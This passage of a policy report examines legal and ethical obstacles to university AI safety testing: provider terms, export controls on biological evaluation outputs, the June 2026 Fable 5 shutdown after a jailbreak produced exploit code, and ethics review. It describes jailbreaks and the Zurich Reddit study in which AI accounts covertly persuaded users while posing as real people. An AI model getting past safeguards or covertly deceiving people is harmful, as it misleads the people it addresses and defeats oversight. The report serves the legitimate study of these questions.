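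Neither HackerOne's launch statement nor CyberScoop's report names an AI provider that has adopted the safe harbor. The launch statement mentions Anthropic only as a HackerOne customer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had answered CyberScoop's request for comment before publication. OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023 on a rival platform, Bugcrowd. Companies that adopt the safe harbor display a badge on their HackerOne page, so a contest organiser can quickly check whether a provider has adopted it.

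### Suspensions, and the Facebook precedent

Few accounts of AI researchers being suspended give names and dates. The clearest case is still that of Reid Southen, whom Midjourney banned repeatedly. In September 2024 *Ars Technica* reported that OpenAI had warned people who tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, and had threatened to cut off their access. Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounties for generative AI, received a warning and complained that it hindered his safety research, but *Ars Technica* did not report that he lost access.

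Stanford HAI makes the stronger claim that companies "often" block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. The evidence for restrictive terms is good, but the evidence for suspensions is a handful of mostly anonymous cases. Nobody outside the companies knows how many researchers were never penalised.

Facebook's action against the Ad Observatory, Edelson and McCoy's study of political adverts at New York University, is better documented. Facebook sent its demand in October 2020 and suspended the researchers' accounts in August 2021. It objected that their browser add-on collected information about people who had not agreed to take part. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names were already public.

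Facebook also said it had to protect users' privacy under its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Two days after the suspension, Samuel Levine, a senior official at the agency, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

Facebook's suspension did damage without a lawsuit. According to Edelson, it also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the project. A university that runs a public evaluation platform is in a similar position, because if the provider closes the university's account, everyone who tests models through that account loses access.

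Edelson and McCoy collected data from real people's browsers, which gave Facebook a privacy argument that an AI company would not have against someone sending prompts from their own account. Still, Facebook publicly used its terms against named academics at a well-known university, despite some damage to its reputation. There is no equally clear example of an AI company doing this.

### Wording or enforcement

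Contract terms do not always prevent what they forbid. Davidson and colleagues cite reports that users made at least 20,000 sexualised images with xAI's Grok, including some of children, in roughly the two weeks after 25 December 2025, although xAI's terms cover child safety and the company had said it would suspend offenders. Researchers also regularly publish jailbreaks of commercial models, in breach of similar terms. A ban that the provider rarely enforces probably does little to deter an individual with an ordinary account.

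Universities have to take the wording of the terms more seriously than researchers acting alone, because an office reads it before a project starts. A professor can run a small audit and hope that the provider doesn't notice, but a contest with a public website, a sponsor and 500 entrants needs the university's signature. The terms may therefore be the larger obstacle to contests and platforms, while fear of suspension may be the larger obstacle to audits. This fits how universities work, but nobody has tested it.

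Providers could report how many accounts they suspended for jailbreaking, how many of those belonged to people at universities, and how many of those people appealed successfully. Contracts offices could count the AI agreements they refused to sign and record which clause was the reason. If providers rarely suspend researchers but contracts offices often refuse to sign, the wording of the terms is deterring research, and something like the Research Use addendum would help most. If universities sign readily and researchers then lose their accounts, providers need to change how they enforce their terms.

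HackerOne's safe harbor could also help test whether the wording of providers' terms discourages university teams from evaluating their models. A provider that adopts it changes its legal promises without necessarily changing how its automated systems flag accounts. If university teams then evaluated that provider's models more than before, relative to those of similar providers that had not adopted it, the old wording had probably been holding them back. If nothing changed, the next step would be to try a promise not to suspend registered researchers.

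## How export rules affect teams with foreign members

Export law applies even when a provider waives its own terms. University teams are especially exposed to it because many of their members are foreign.

### Deemed exports under two sets of rules

The Commerce Department's deemed export rule covers any release of controlled technology or source code to a "foreign person" inside the United States. The term excludes American citizens and green card holders but includes most students and postdocs on visas. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the release counts as an export to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of a tester in Washington who exports controlled information to Britain by sending results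 that contain it to a British colleague in California.

In export rules, "technology" means only the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A model's general essay about viruses is not technology, but a working method for producing a listed virus may be.

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the roles of three departments. The Commerce Department applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to civilian items that also have military uses. The State Department applies the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) to weapons and military data. The Treasury enforces sanctions, which depend mostly on who receives something.

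| | EAR (Commerce) | ITAR (State) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological example | An unpublished method for producing ricin or Nipah virus | A method for turning anthrax into a weapon |
| Nationality that counts | The most recent citizenship or permanent residence | Every citizenship the person has ever held, and any permanent residence |
| Colleagues from allied countries | Often need no licence | Need authorisation for data on biological agents |

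A university can be civilly liable under either set of rules even if it broke them unintentionally. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### The exclusion for open research

Under the EAR, the fundamental research exclusion covers information that arises during research if the researchers intend to publish it. Foreign members of the team can therefore see drafts, data and failed attempts before the paper appears. The exclusion applies only if the research is of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share, and the team has not accepted restrictions on it for proprietary or national security reasons.

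A team can lose the exclusion by signing a contract that restricts publication. The exclusion does not cover results that a sponsor can block from publication, but a sponsor may check a draft for patentable ideas or its own confidential information without affecting the exclusion. The non-disclosure agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic require for jailbreaks involving biological weapons could remove the exclusion for the jailbreaks they cover. The State Department's version applies only to accredited American institutions. It does not apply if the university accepts limits on publication, or if government funding comes with specific controls on who may see the results.

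The exclusion covers what a project produces, but not controlled information given to the team to work with. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the exclusion as applying to technology "released to conduct fundamental research", but under a note to the regulation, it does not cover that technology. If a provider sends a university a confidential file on its model's most dangerous biological answers, any controlled technology in the file stays controlled, even if the team publishes all its own findings.

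No 2026 rule appears to have narrowed the exclusion. The year's main export rule, issued in November, deals with chips and data centres, and the changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) do not address fundamental research. A funding condition may still restrict some teams. *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation plans to bar researchers it funds, starting in fiscal 2027, from working with organisations on the government's restricted-party lists.

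### Biological evaluations

To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, evaluators ask it to design pathogen sequences, write laboratory protocols and discuss weapons at length. They record its answers and how easily they got past its safeguards. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlled information can turn up at almost every stage:

- **Prompts.** A Canadian researcher who designs prompts to draw out a method for making ricin may be handling technology under the EAR.
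- **Test protocols.** An American evaluator who shares a protocol with a British colleague may be exporting ITAR data if it reveals how to weaponise anthrax spores.
- **Reports.** A European academic at an American university who analyses a report on a model's dangerous abilities may be receiving information controlled under either set of rules.
- **Repairs.** Fixing a model's safeguards can mean passing the same information to the people who do the fixing.

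Models seem able to produce controlled information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports tests by the Law Reform Institute, a policy organisation, on public models from four leading American developers. The institute worked with a former State Department classification expert and judged that every model produced information that ITAR would probably control in at least one category of weapon. The testers used plain questions and no jailbreaks, so a red-teaming contest would probably extract more. They did not build anything to check that the answers were right, and they did not disclose the categories.

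Neither set of rules covers published information, so much of a model's output is exempt. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. Just Security argues that public access to the model does not make such instructions "published", because only one user receives them.

An expert needs hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled. The University of Alabama's *Export-Controlled Biological Materials and Chemicals*, an example of the help a campus can offer, lists controlled organisms, toxins and chemicals, including fungi that attack crops. A researcher can use the list to check whether an organism is controlled, but not whether a short text about it contains controlled technology.

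Under the EAR, teams can share much controlled biological technology without a licence with nationals of the Australia Group's 43 members, which cooperate to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Another exception covers sharing with foreign government agencies that work with the United States or an ally on biodefence. ITAR has some exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but they exclude biological agents, so a team handling ITAR data must restrict it to Americans and green card holders or get authorisation from the State Department.

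A first licence from either department can take a month or more. Bloomfield and colleagues contrast this with AI companies' attempts to finish pre-release evaluations in a few weeks. A university audit usually has no launch date to meet, so the wait may do less harm, unless the access granted by the provider or the postdoc's contract is about to run out. Both departments can also issue authorisations that last several years and cover named foreign recipients. These would suit a laboratory with a stable team, but not a contest whose entrants are unknown until registration closes.

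A separate part of the EAR bars "U.S. persons" anywhere in the world from knowingly providing a service that "may assist or benefit" the design or production of biological weapons. *Don't Forget the Catch-All*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that this applies even if nothing involved is of American origin. An American professor testing a Chinese model in London would therefore have to comply. This rule counts anyone physically in the United States as a U.S. person, so a Canadian postdoc in Ohio is a U.S. person under this rule but a foreign person under the deemed export rule.

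Bloomfield and colleagues think that testing a model in good faith should not count as assisting a weapons programme, because the testing is meant to prevent misuse. They worry that without a statement from the Commerce Department, researchers may avoid the work for fear of prison.

They want both departments to publish guidance and create narrow exemptions for biological evaluations. Approved organisations could then share controlled information with foreign specialists without applying each time. The conditions might include sharing only with low-risk countries, screening staff, keeping records for government inspection, and undergoing regular audits. A university biosecurity laboratory could probably meet these conditions, but a public contest probably could not, because its organisers do not know the entrants well enough to screen them.

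They also concede that export law gives companies a reason to test in advance what their models will reveal, because a company may have made an illegal export if its public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user. Removing the controls altogether would weaken that incentive, but the proposed exemption would keep companies liable for what their public models release.

The legal argument is detailed, but Bloomfield and colleagues do not identify any evaluation that a licence requirement delayed or stopped. Khawam and Schnabel both work at the Law Reform Institute, so the institute's tests do not independently confirm their argument. OpenAI provides some support. In October 2025, it told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear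 risks. OpenAI knows how its own evaluations work, but it would benefit from lighter rules.

### A Canadian postdoc reads a dangerous answer

Suppose a Canadian postdoc on a work visa at an American university jailbreaks a commercial model and receives a full method for producing ricin. The method is not controlled if it repeats a published paper, but it may be technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if the model has filled gaps in the published literature. Even then, she can probably read it without a licence because Canada belongs to the Australia Group.

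If the model had explained how to turn anthrax into a weapon, ITAR could apply, and the university would probably need the State Department's authorisation for the postdoc to read the answer, even though she is Canadian. A colleague from South Africa, which is outside the Australia Group, might need a licence even for the ricin method. If the postdoc had been an Iranian citizen before she became Canadian, Commerce would treat her as Canadian, while the State Department would count both nationalities.

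When a foreign team member tests a model, she reads its answer before anyone can classify it under the export rules. Just Security argues that the exporter is then the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access, and that a jailbreak would not automatically excuse the company. If an American colleague obtained the answer and forwarded it to her, the university would be the more likely exporter.

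If the team plans to publish the method, the fundamental research exclusion would probably take it outside the EAR, and any colleague could read it. This is not certain, because a company might argue that the model's answer is material supplied for the research and not a result of it. The ITAR exclusion is narrower. It covers information that is generally available to the public, so it does not cover a method the team has yet to publish.

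A responsible team would keep the method out of its paper, but withholding it, even purely for safety, can remove it from the EAR's exclusion. Under a note to that exclusion, technology in research results that is otherwise within the EAR's scope becomes subject to the EAR once the researchers or their institution decide to keep it restricted, even if no sponsor asked for secrecy.

The team can still publish how often the model gave dangerous answers and which safeguards failed, as long as those findings do not contain the controlled technology. The team needs a technology control plan for the files it withholds, usually with a log of who opens them. The Canadian postdoc could probably keep working on the ricin files under the Australia Group route, but the South African colleague might have to stop.

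If the team keeps a jailbreak confidential for the usual 90 days while the provider fixes it, the results can qualify for the exclusion again once the restriction ends. But foreign members could be denied access to the files during those 90 days, when the team is most likely to be working on them.

Under the EAR, a team that plans to publish a ricin method may have fewer compliance obligations than one that keeps it confidential, although SecureBio and government evaluators recommend confidentiality for safety. A team that sincerely plans to publish could still break the rule on assisting weapons development.

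### Eighteen days in June 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, an executive order had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

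Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Anthropic then needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

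The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, as Anthropic told customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic said that weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives the government's version, which came from former White House AI czar David Sacks. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

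On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the shutdown lasted 18 days. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems, work on standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, but flagged harmless coding requests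 more often.

No effects on university evaluations are documented. Any team testing Fable 5 would have lost access to it for 18 days, whatever its members' nationalities. An audit could probably have waited that long, but a contest held that month would have had to drop the model. The directive's wording would also have excluded staff of the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. The exemption for infrastructure organisations would not have helped most universities.

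The episode may have lasting effects on contests. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown so it could collect information on citizenship and nationality. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), told developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish AI users' nationality. If a similar directive let Americans keep their access, a university with 500 entrants using one account might have to check each entrant's nationality to comply.

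### Whether using a model is an export

Treating the use of a model as an export contradicted years of official advice. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, as long as they receive no code or controlled technology. Companies relied on those opinions, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

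The deemed export rule also requires a "release", which means that technology is revealed to somebody. Harvard Law Review points out that a person who prompts Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.

Commerce could answer this objection in two ways. It could argue that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, so access eventually gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the deemed export rule does not cover the release of object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could also argue that an individual reply can be technology, for instance if it helps someone carry out a cyberattack. That argument fits the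 regulations better, but the letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not specify any kind of reply.

The letter's legal basis was also unusual. It cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet it covered foreigners from every country. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein thought the framework "facially plausible" but doubted that remote use was an export. After the letter became public, the Harvard Law Review called its legal backing "novel and uncertain".

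A court may never decide the question. Legion LegalTech, a company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left little for a court to remedy.

Congress could settle whether the Commerce Department may regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce that power. Mayer Brown reads the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked it. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that such restrictions could disrupt AI use at American universities, but gives no case of this happening.

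The November rule addressed remote access more narrowly. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that sells large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. The law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

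The November rule also removed a possible problem for university testers by formally ending a Biden-era control on the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration had declined to enforce that control since May 2025. A foreign student at an American university can therefore generally send prompts to a commercial model without an export licence, unless Commerce issues another letter like the one in June. The content of the model's answers is still the harder question.

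### Contest entrants and prizes

Sanctions can apply to a contest that involves no controlled technology. The US Treasury lists people and organisations that Americans generally may not deal with, wherever those parties are. Broad embargoes also cover most dealings with people in certain places, such as Iran and North Korea. An Iranian student living in Ohio, for example, may be able to enter a contest that an Iranian student in Tehran cannot. An organiser therefore needs to know both who the entrants are and where they are.

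Some contests refuse prizes to people under sanctions, but they may still violate the sanctions by giving those people free use of commercial models, because sanctions can forbid services as well as payments. Harvard Law Review notes that the Russia sanctions cover certain "cloud-based services". These may include running an AI model for an entrant in Moscow, depending on the service, so a lawyer should check before registration opens.

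The main sanctions statute does not let the government restrict "informational materials". This exemption helps teams exchange finished papers, but it is less likely to protect a cash prize or an account on a contest platform.

Screening at registration takes more work than checking only the winners, because organisers must check every entrant's name and place of residence. But without it, they may discover after the contest that an ineligible person has used the university's accounts for a month. It also lets them check each team member individually, so they don't first learn that one is ineligible when the team wins. Organisers can reduce the work by letting anyone read the tasks and download a published dataset, and screening only the people who want model access or a prize.

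### What guidance would settle

Commerce and State could answer several of these questions without new legislation. The most useful step for universities would be to confirm that withholding results for safety does not void the fundamental research exclusion. Foreign members could then keep working on dangerous outputs that never appear in the paper. Commerce would probably have to amend its regulation to confirm this, because the current note suggests the opposite. Guidance could at least explain how to separate the withheld technology from the rest of a project.

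Universities also need to know who the exporter is when a foreign tester extracts controlled information from a company's model. A university mainly has to control what its staff pass on afterwards if the company is the exporter, but has to decide who may run the test if it is the exporter itself. Universities would also benefit from a statement that good-faith testing does not count as "assisting" weapons development, and guaranteed response times for licence applications would help them plan.

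The Commerce Department has already exempted some deemed exports without exempting the technology itself. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes an earlier rule with a general licence that lets organisations share certain controlled technology with foreign colleagues if they report each year. A similar licence for biological evaluations could let universities keep teams with foreign members while giving the government a record of who saw what.

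American guidance would not settle how other countries' export rules apply to partners abroad. *Regulating Transfers of AI Algorithms, Training Data and Models*, from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds that international export standards are open to interpretation when applied to AI and that many governments are unsure how to apply them. A British university that sends its own hazardous results to an American partner would still need guidance from the British government.

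## When ethics review applies and what it catches

Ethics boards protect the people whom researchers study. In much AI testing, researchers study only a model, so a contest in which 500 people test a model may not need ethics review. A questionnaire for 20 of those people may need review, because the researchers could then be studying them too.

The main US rules are in the Common Rule, a regulation that about 20 federal departments and agencies share. It covers research on people when one of those agencies conducts or pays for it, and many universities apply it to their other research on people too. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives the current wording.

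### Which evaluations study people

The Common Rule applies to a project only if it is research and involves human subjects. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and explicitly includes testing and evaluation. An audit that a team plans to publish is therefore usually research, while a university's trial of three chatbots to decide which one to buy usually is not.

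A human subject is a living person about whom the researcher obtains information by interacting with them or intervening in their surroundings. People also count if the researcher obtains, uses or generates private information that identifies them. In most AI cases, the answer depends on whether the information is about the person. A nurse who tells a researcher how many beds a ward has is not a human subject, because the information is about the ward.

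A team that sends 2,000 fixed questions to a model and scores the answers has no human subjects. A privacy test might be an exception. If the model reveals a living patient's medical record, the team has arguably obtained private information about that patient, who may then count as a human subject even if they don't know about the study.

A contest that studies only the model is usually outside the rule as well, because the organisers use entrants' prompts to learn which attacks work. If they later decided to compare students with professionals, they would be studying the entrants, using data they had collected for another purpose. The rule exempts some such reuse, for instance if the researchers record the data without identifiers and do not contact the entrants. Organisers who might want such a comparison would do better to consult the board before registration opens, while they can still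 ask entrants for consent.

Entrants in a contest are clearly human subjects if the contest aims to measure their skill, background or habits. So are users in a trial of how a model affects people, because giving someone a chatbot that behaves in a particular way is an intervention.

### Exempt, expedited and full review

Having human subjects does not always mean a long review. The Common Rule has several levels:

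| Level | Typical project | Who decides | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | An anonymous survey of entrants | Whoever the university appoints | They can find that the project is not exempt |
| Exempt with limited review | A survey that records names and sensitive answers | Often one board member, who checks privacy and confidentiality | Only the full board can |
| Expedited | A minimal-risk study in a category that HHS lists, or a minor change to an approved study | The chair or one or more experienced members | Only the full board can |
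| Full | Everything else | A majority of the members at a meeting | Yes, with written reasons |

"Minimal risk" means no more harm or discomfort than people face in daily life or in routine examinations. HHS's list of research categories eligible for expedited review dates from 1998, long before trials of chatbots like today's.

Two exemptions matter most for AI evaluations. One covers surveys, interviews and tests of ability, and the other covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. These interventions must be brief and harmless, and the researcher must have no reason to think that subjects will find them offensive or embarrassing. HHS gives playing an online game as an example. A contest to get a chatbot to write film plots might qualify, but one in which entrants try to make it produce racist abuse probably would not, because the organisers would have reason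 to think that entrants will find the output offensive.

The second exemption also excludes deception, unless subjects agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them or keep them unaware of the study's purpose. Researchers running a trial of covert persuasion therefore have to get that agreement or go through a fuller review.

Once a board has approved a study, the researchers also need its approval for changes, except those needed to remove an immediate hazard. If a provider suspends the organisers' account on the first evening of a contest and they want to substitute another model, they may need the board's agreement before they collect more data about entrants. A single reviewer can approve a minor change, but only if one is available that evening.

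### When one board acts for several institutions

Contests often involve several institutions, and separate reviews can produce conflicting instructions. A reliance agreement lets one institution use another's review board. For research that needs review, the Common Rule requires both institutions to document the arrangement and each one's responsibilities. Since 2020, federally funded studies involving several American institutions have had to use a single board for the American part of the work, with some exceptions.

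*A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (Hitaj, Denker and colleagues, 2025) describes contests that tested whether false clues could lead hackers down dead ends. SRI International, a non-profit research institute, and its partners ran the contests at security conferences in Bangkok and Turin. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) reviewed the plans through an authorisation agreement with SRI.

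The organisers recorded every keystroke, command and web page, took video of the screen, and gave entrants personality and reasoning tests. To protect entrants, they collected no names or email addresses, assigned random handles, and let people withdraw or have their data deleted. The top three entrants won digital gift cards worth $400, $300 and $100.

IHMC belonged to the wider project team but took no part in analysing the data. The Common Rule bars board members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest, but it does not bar an institution from reviewing work in which it has a stake. Every university board that reviews its own professors is in much the same position. The safeguard is modest, since each board needs only one member with no ties to the institution.

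### How three universities review AI

The federal text does not mention AI, so universities have written their own guidance. The University of Washington's guidance, introduced in August 2025, applies only to studies that are led by medical school researchers and that recruit the university's patients or use its medical data. Those researchers must complete an extra form on AI. For projects that develop an AI system, the board reviews one stage at a time, from early exploration through validation to use in care. Each new stage needs a new application or an amendment. Early stages usually get expedited review.

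Washington has also broadened its interpretation of "human subject". Some studies of data with the names removed now need review because AI might identify the people the data describe.

The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* applies to human research in any department. Since May 2026, Michigan's application form has included a question on whether a study uses AI to interact with participants, analyse data or produce results that guide the study. Using AI to draft documents or meeting notes does not count. Researchers must describe what data enter the system and whether an outside company receives them. They must also tell participants about AI's risks and its role in the study, though they may omit its role if they can justify doing so.

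Michigan researchers also need approval before they change how a study uses AI. A provider may update a commercial model halfway through a trial, and it is unclear whether the researchers would then have to stop and file an amendment. A review board could address this by approving a range of model versions at the start.

Huang (2026), who has reviewed studies for Emory University's institutional review board since 2016, proposes a narrower approach in the presentation *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*. Huang argues that a flaw in an AI system concerns the board only if it affects participants and could change what the board requires. For example, a chatbot that gives cancer patients invented advice has a safety problem, while a program that mislabels tumours in old scans has a scientific one. Huang would usually bring in an AI expert when participants talk to a chatbot with no fixed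 script, when AI influences decisions about them, or when it can act on its own in ways that could affect them. The presentation is Huang's own view, not Emory policy.

All three universities concentrate on participants and their data, and none deals with red teaming. Washington and Huang write mainly about medicine. A Washington computer scientist running a jailbreaking contest would not need the medical school's AI form, and the organizers of a Michigan contest that studied only the model would probably never reach the new questions.

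### A contest that studied 41 of its 95 entrants

Ethics review seems to have gone smoothly for the campus cybersecurity contest in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. Researchers at IBM and William & Mary, a university in Virginia, wrote 17 new hacking challenges for it. They invited all 95 competitors to join the study, and 41 agreed.

The 41 participants signed up at a desk before the start. After giving consent, they filled in a survey about their experience, watched a two-minute training video and received accounts on an AI assistant that recorded their conversations. They answered another survey at the end. The researchers analysed 2,299 chat messages and found that many teams worked with the assistant at first but later handed it whole tasks.

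The other 54 could compete without becoming subjects, whereas the SRI contests admitted only people who consented. The William & Mary arrangement is fairer to entrants, but the results may not hold for those who declined, who could have been better hackers or more concerned about privacy.

At the same event, the researchers ran AI agents on the 17 challenges alongside the human teams, and the best agent scored enough to come second. The agent test had no human subjects, so only the study of the competitors needed ethics approval.

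One of the 41 was a school pupil. If that pupil was under 18, the exemption for benign interventions could not have applied, and the researchers would normally have needed a parent's permission. Open contests can attract teenagers, so organisers who want to study entrants should set a minimum age early.

### Harms that boards may not consider

When a contest studies only the model, its entrants are not human subjects, so a board has no duty to consider their wellbeing, even if they have to read threats or descriptions of sexual violence. The same is true of the research assistants who label the outputs, and an assistant who reads thousands of answers may see far more disturbing material than any entrant.

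Experience with content moderation gives some reason for concern. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Most contest entrants see such material for hours rather than months and can stop when they like, so their risk is probably lower. Organisers can still reduce it without a board's permission by describing the material before people register, letting them skip categories, hiding images until someone chooses to open them, and sharing out the labelling.

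Bystanders get little protection in advance, because the Common Rule requires boards to weigh the benefits of the research against risks to subjects. Researchers must report unexpected problems that put "subjects or others" at risk, but these reports come after the problem has occurred. The duty also applies only to projects under the board's oversight, which would not include a test of AI agents that studied no people.

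The rule also bars boards from considering the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when they weigh risks, which excludes one of the main dangers of safety testing. An ethics board could approve a study of the entrants in the invented contest's biology category and properly ignore what criminals might do with the entrants' prompts. This limit is reasonable because without it a board could block a study whose findings might lead to policies its members disliked. But it means someone else at the university has to decide whether to release the data.

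### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

An ethics committee can see a problem and have no power to act on it, as happened with a study of AI persuasion that began at the University of Zurich. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, a researcher there submitted four planned studies to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. One would use AI bots on Reddit.

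The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But the university told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are recommendations and are not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

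The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, others argue against it, and the author awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in a draft abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* They assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of AI reply:

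- Generic replies, for which the models saw only the post.
- Personalised replies, for which another model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.
- Replies from a model trained on comments that had won deltas in the past.

For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and an AI judge picked one through a knockout tournament. An account that appeared to belong to a person then posted the winning draft, typically after about 15 minutes. The team said one of its members had checked every comment for harmful content. Even so, the forum's moderators reported comments written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The instructions to the model for guessing users' characteristics falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

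The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 AI comments. The team commented on 1,061 posts, then excluded those no longer on the forum, leaving 478. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, and replies in the forum's own style 9%. Human commenters earned one about 3% of the time.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the team lost more than half its posts and a delta does not show a lasting change of mind. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, also criticises the lack of controls for trolls and for other bots on the forum.

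The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reports that the researchers told the moderators about the experiment afterwards, in March 2025. They admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators complained to the university, then told the forum's users on 26 April.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the faculty's ethics commission investigated the complaint and gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The moderators also wanted the university to block publication, but the university replied that it had no power to do so, and that suppressing the study would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, who studies information science at the University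 of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the experiment had broken the company's user agreement and that Reddit was contacting the university and the researchers with "formal legal demands". The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments begin.

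Accounts conflict over who approved what. The researchers wrote in their abstract that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. Pursuit reports that the approval covered arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers never sought approval for the change to personalised replies. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, and that the researchers, not the university, were therefore responsible for it.

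Whichever account is right, the committee noticed the main problems in time. If the researchers had followed its advice on Reddit's rules, they could not have run the experiment in this form. But the committee had no power to make them follow it, and may also have lost track of the project when the project leader changed jobs.

An American board could have refused permission if the Common Rule applied, but it might not have. Boards can waive consent for minimal-risk research that would be impracticable without a waiver, and the Zurich reply described the risks as minimal even after the complaints. The power to refuse helps only if the board takes the harm seriously, including harm to a community whose members no longer know whether they are arguing with a person.

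The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first, and had done so before. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on the forum's users.

### Covert persuasion with consent

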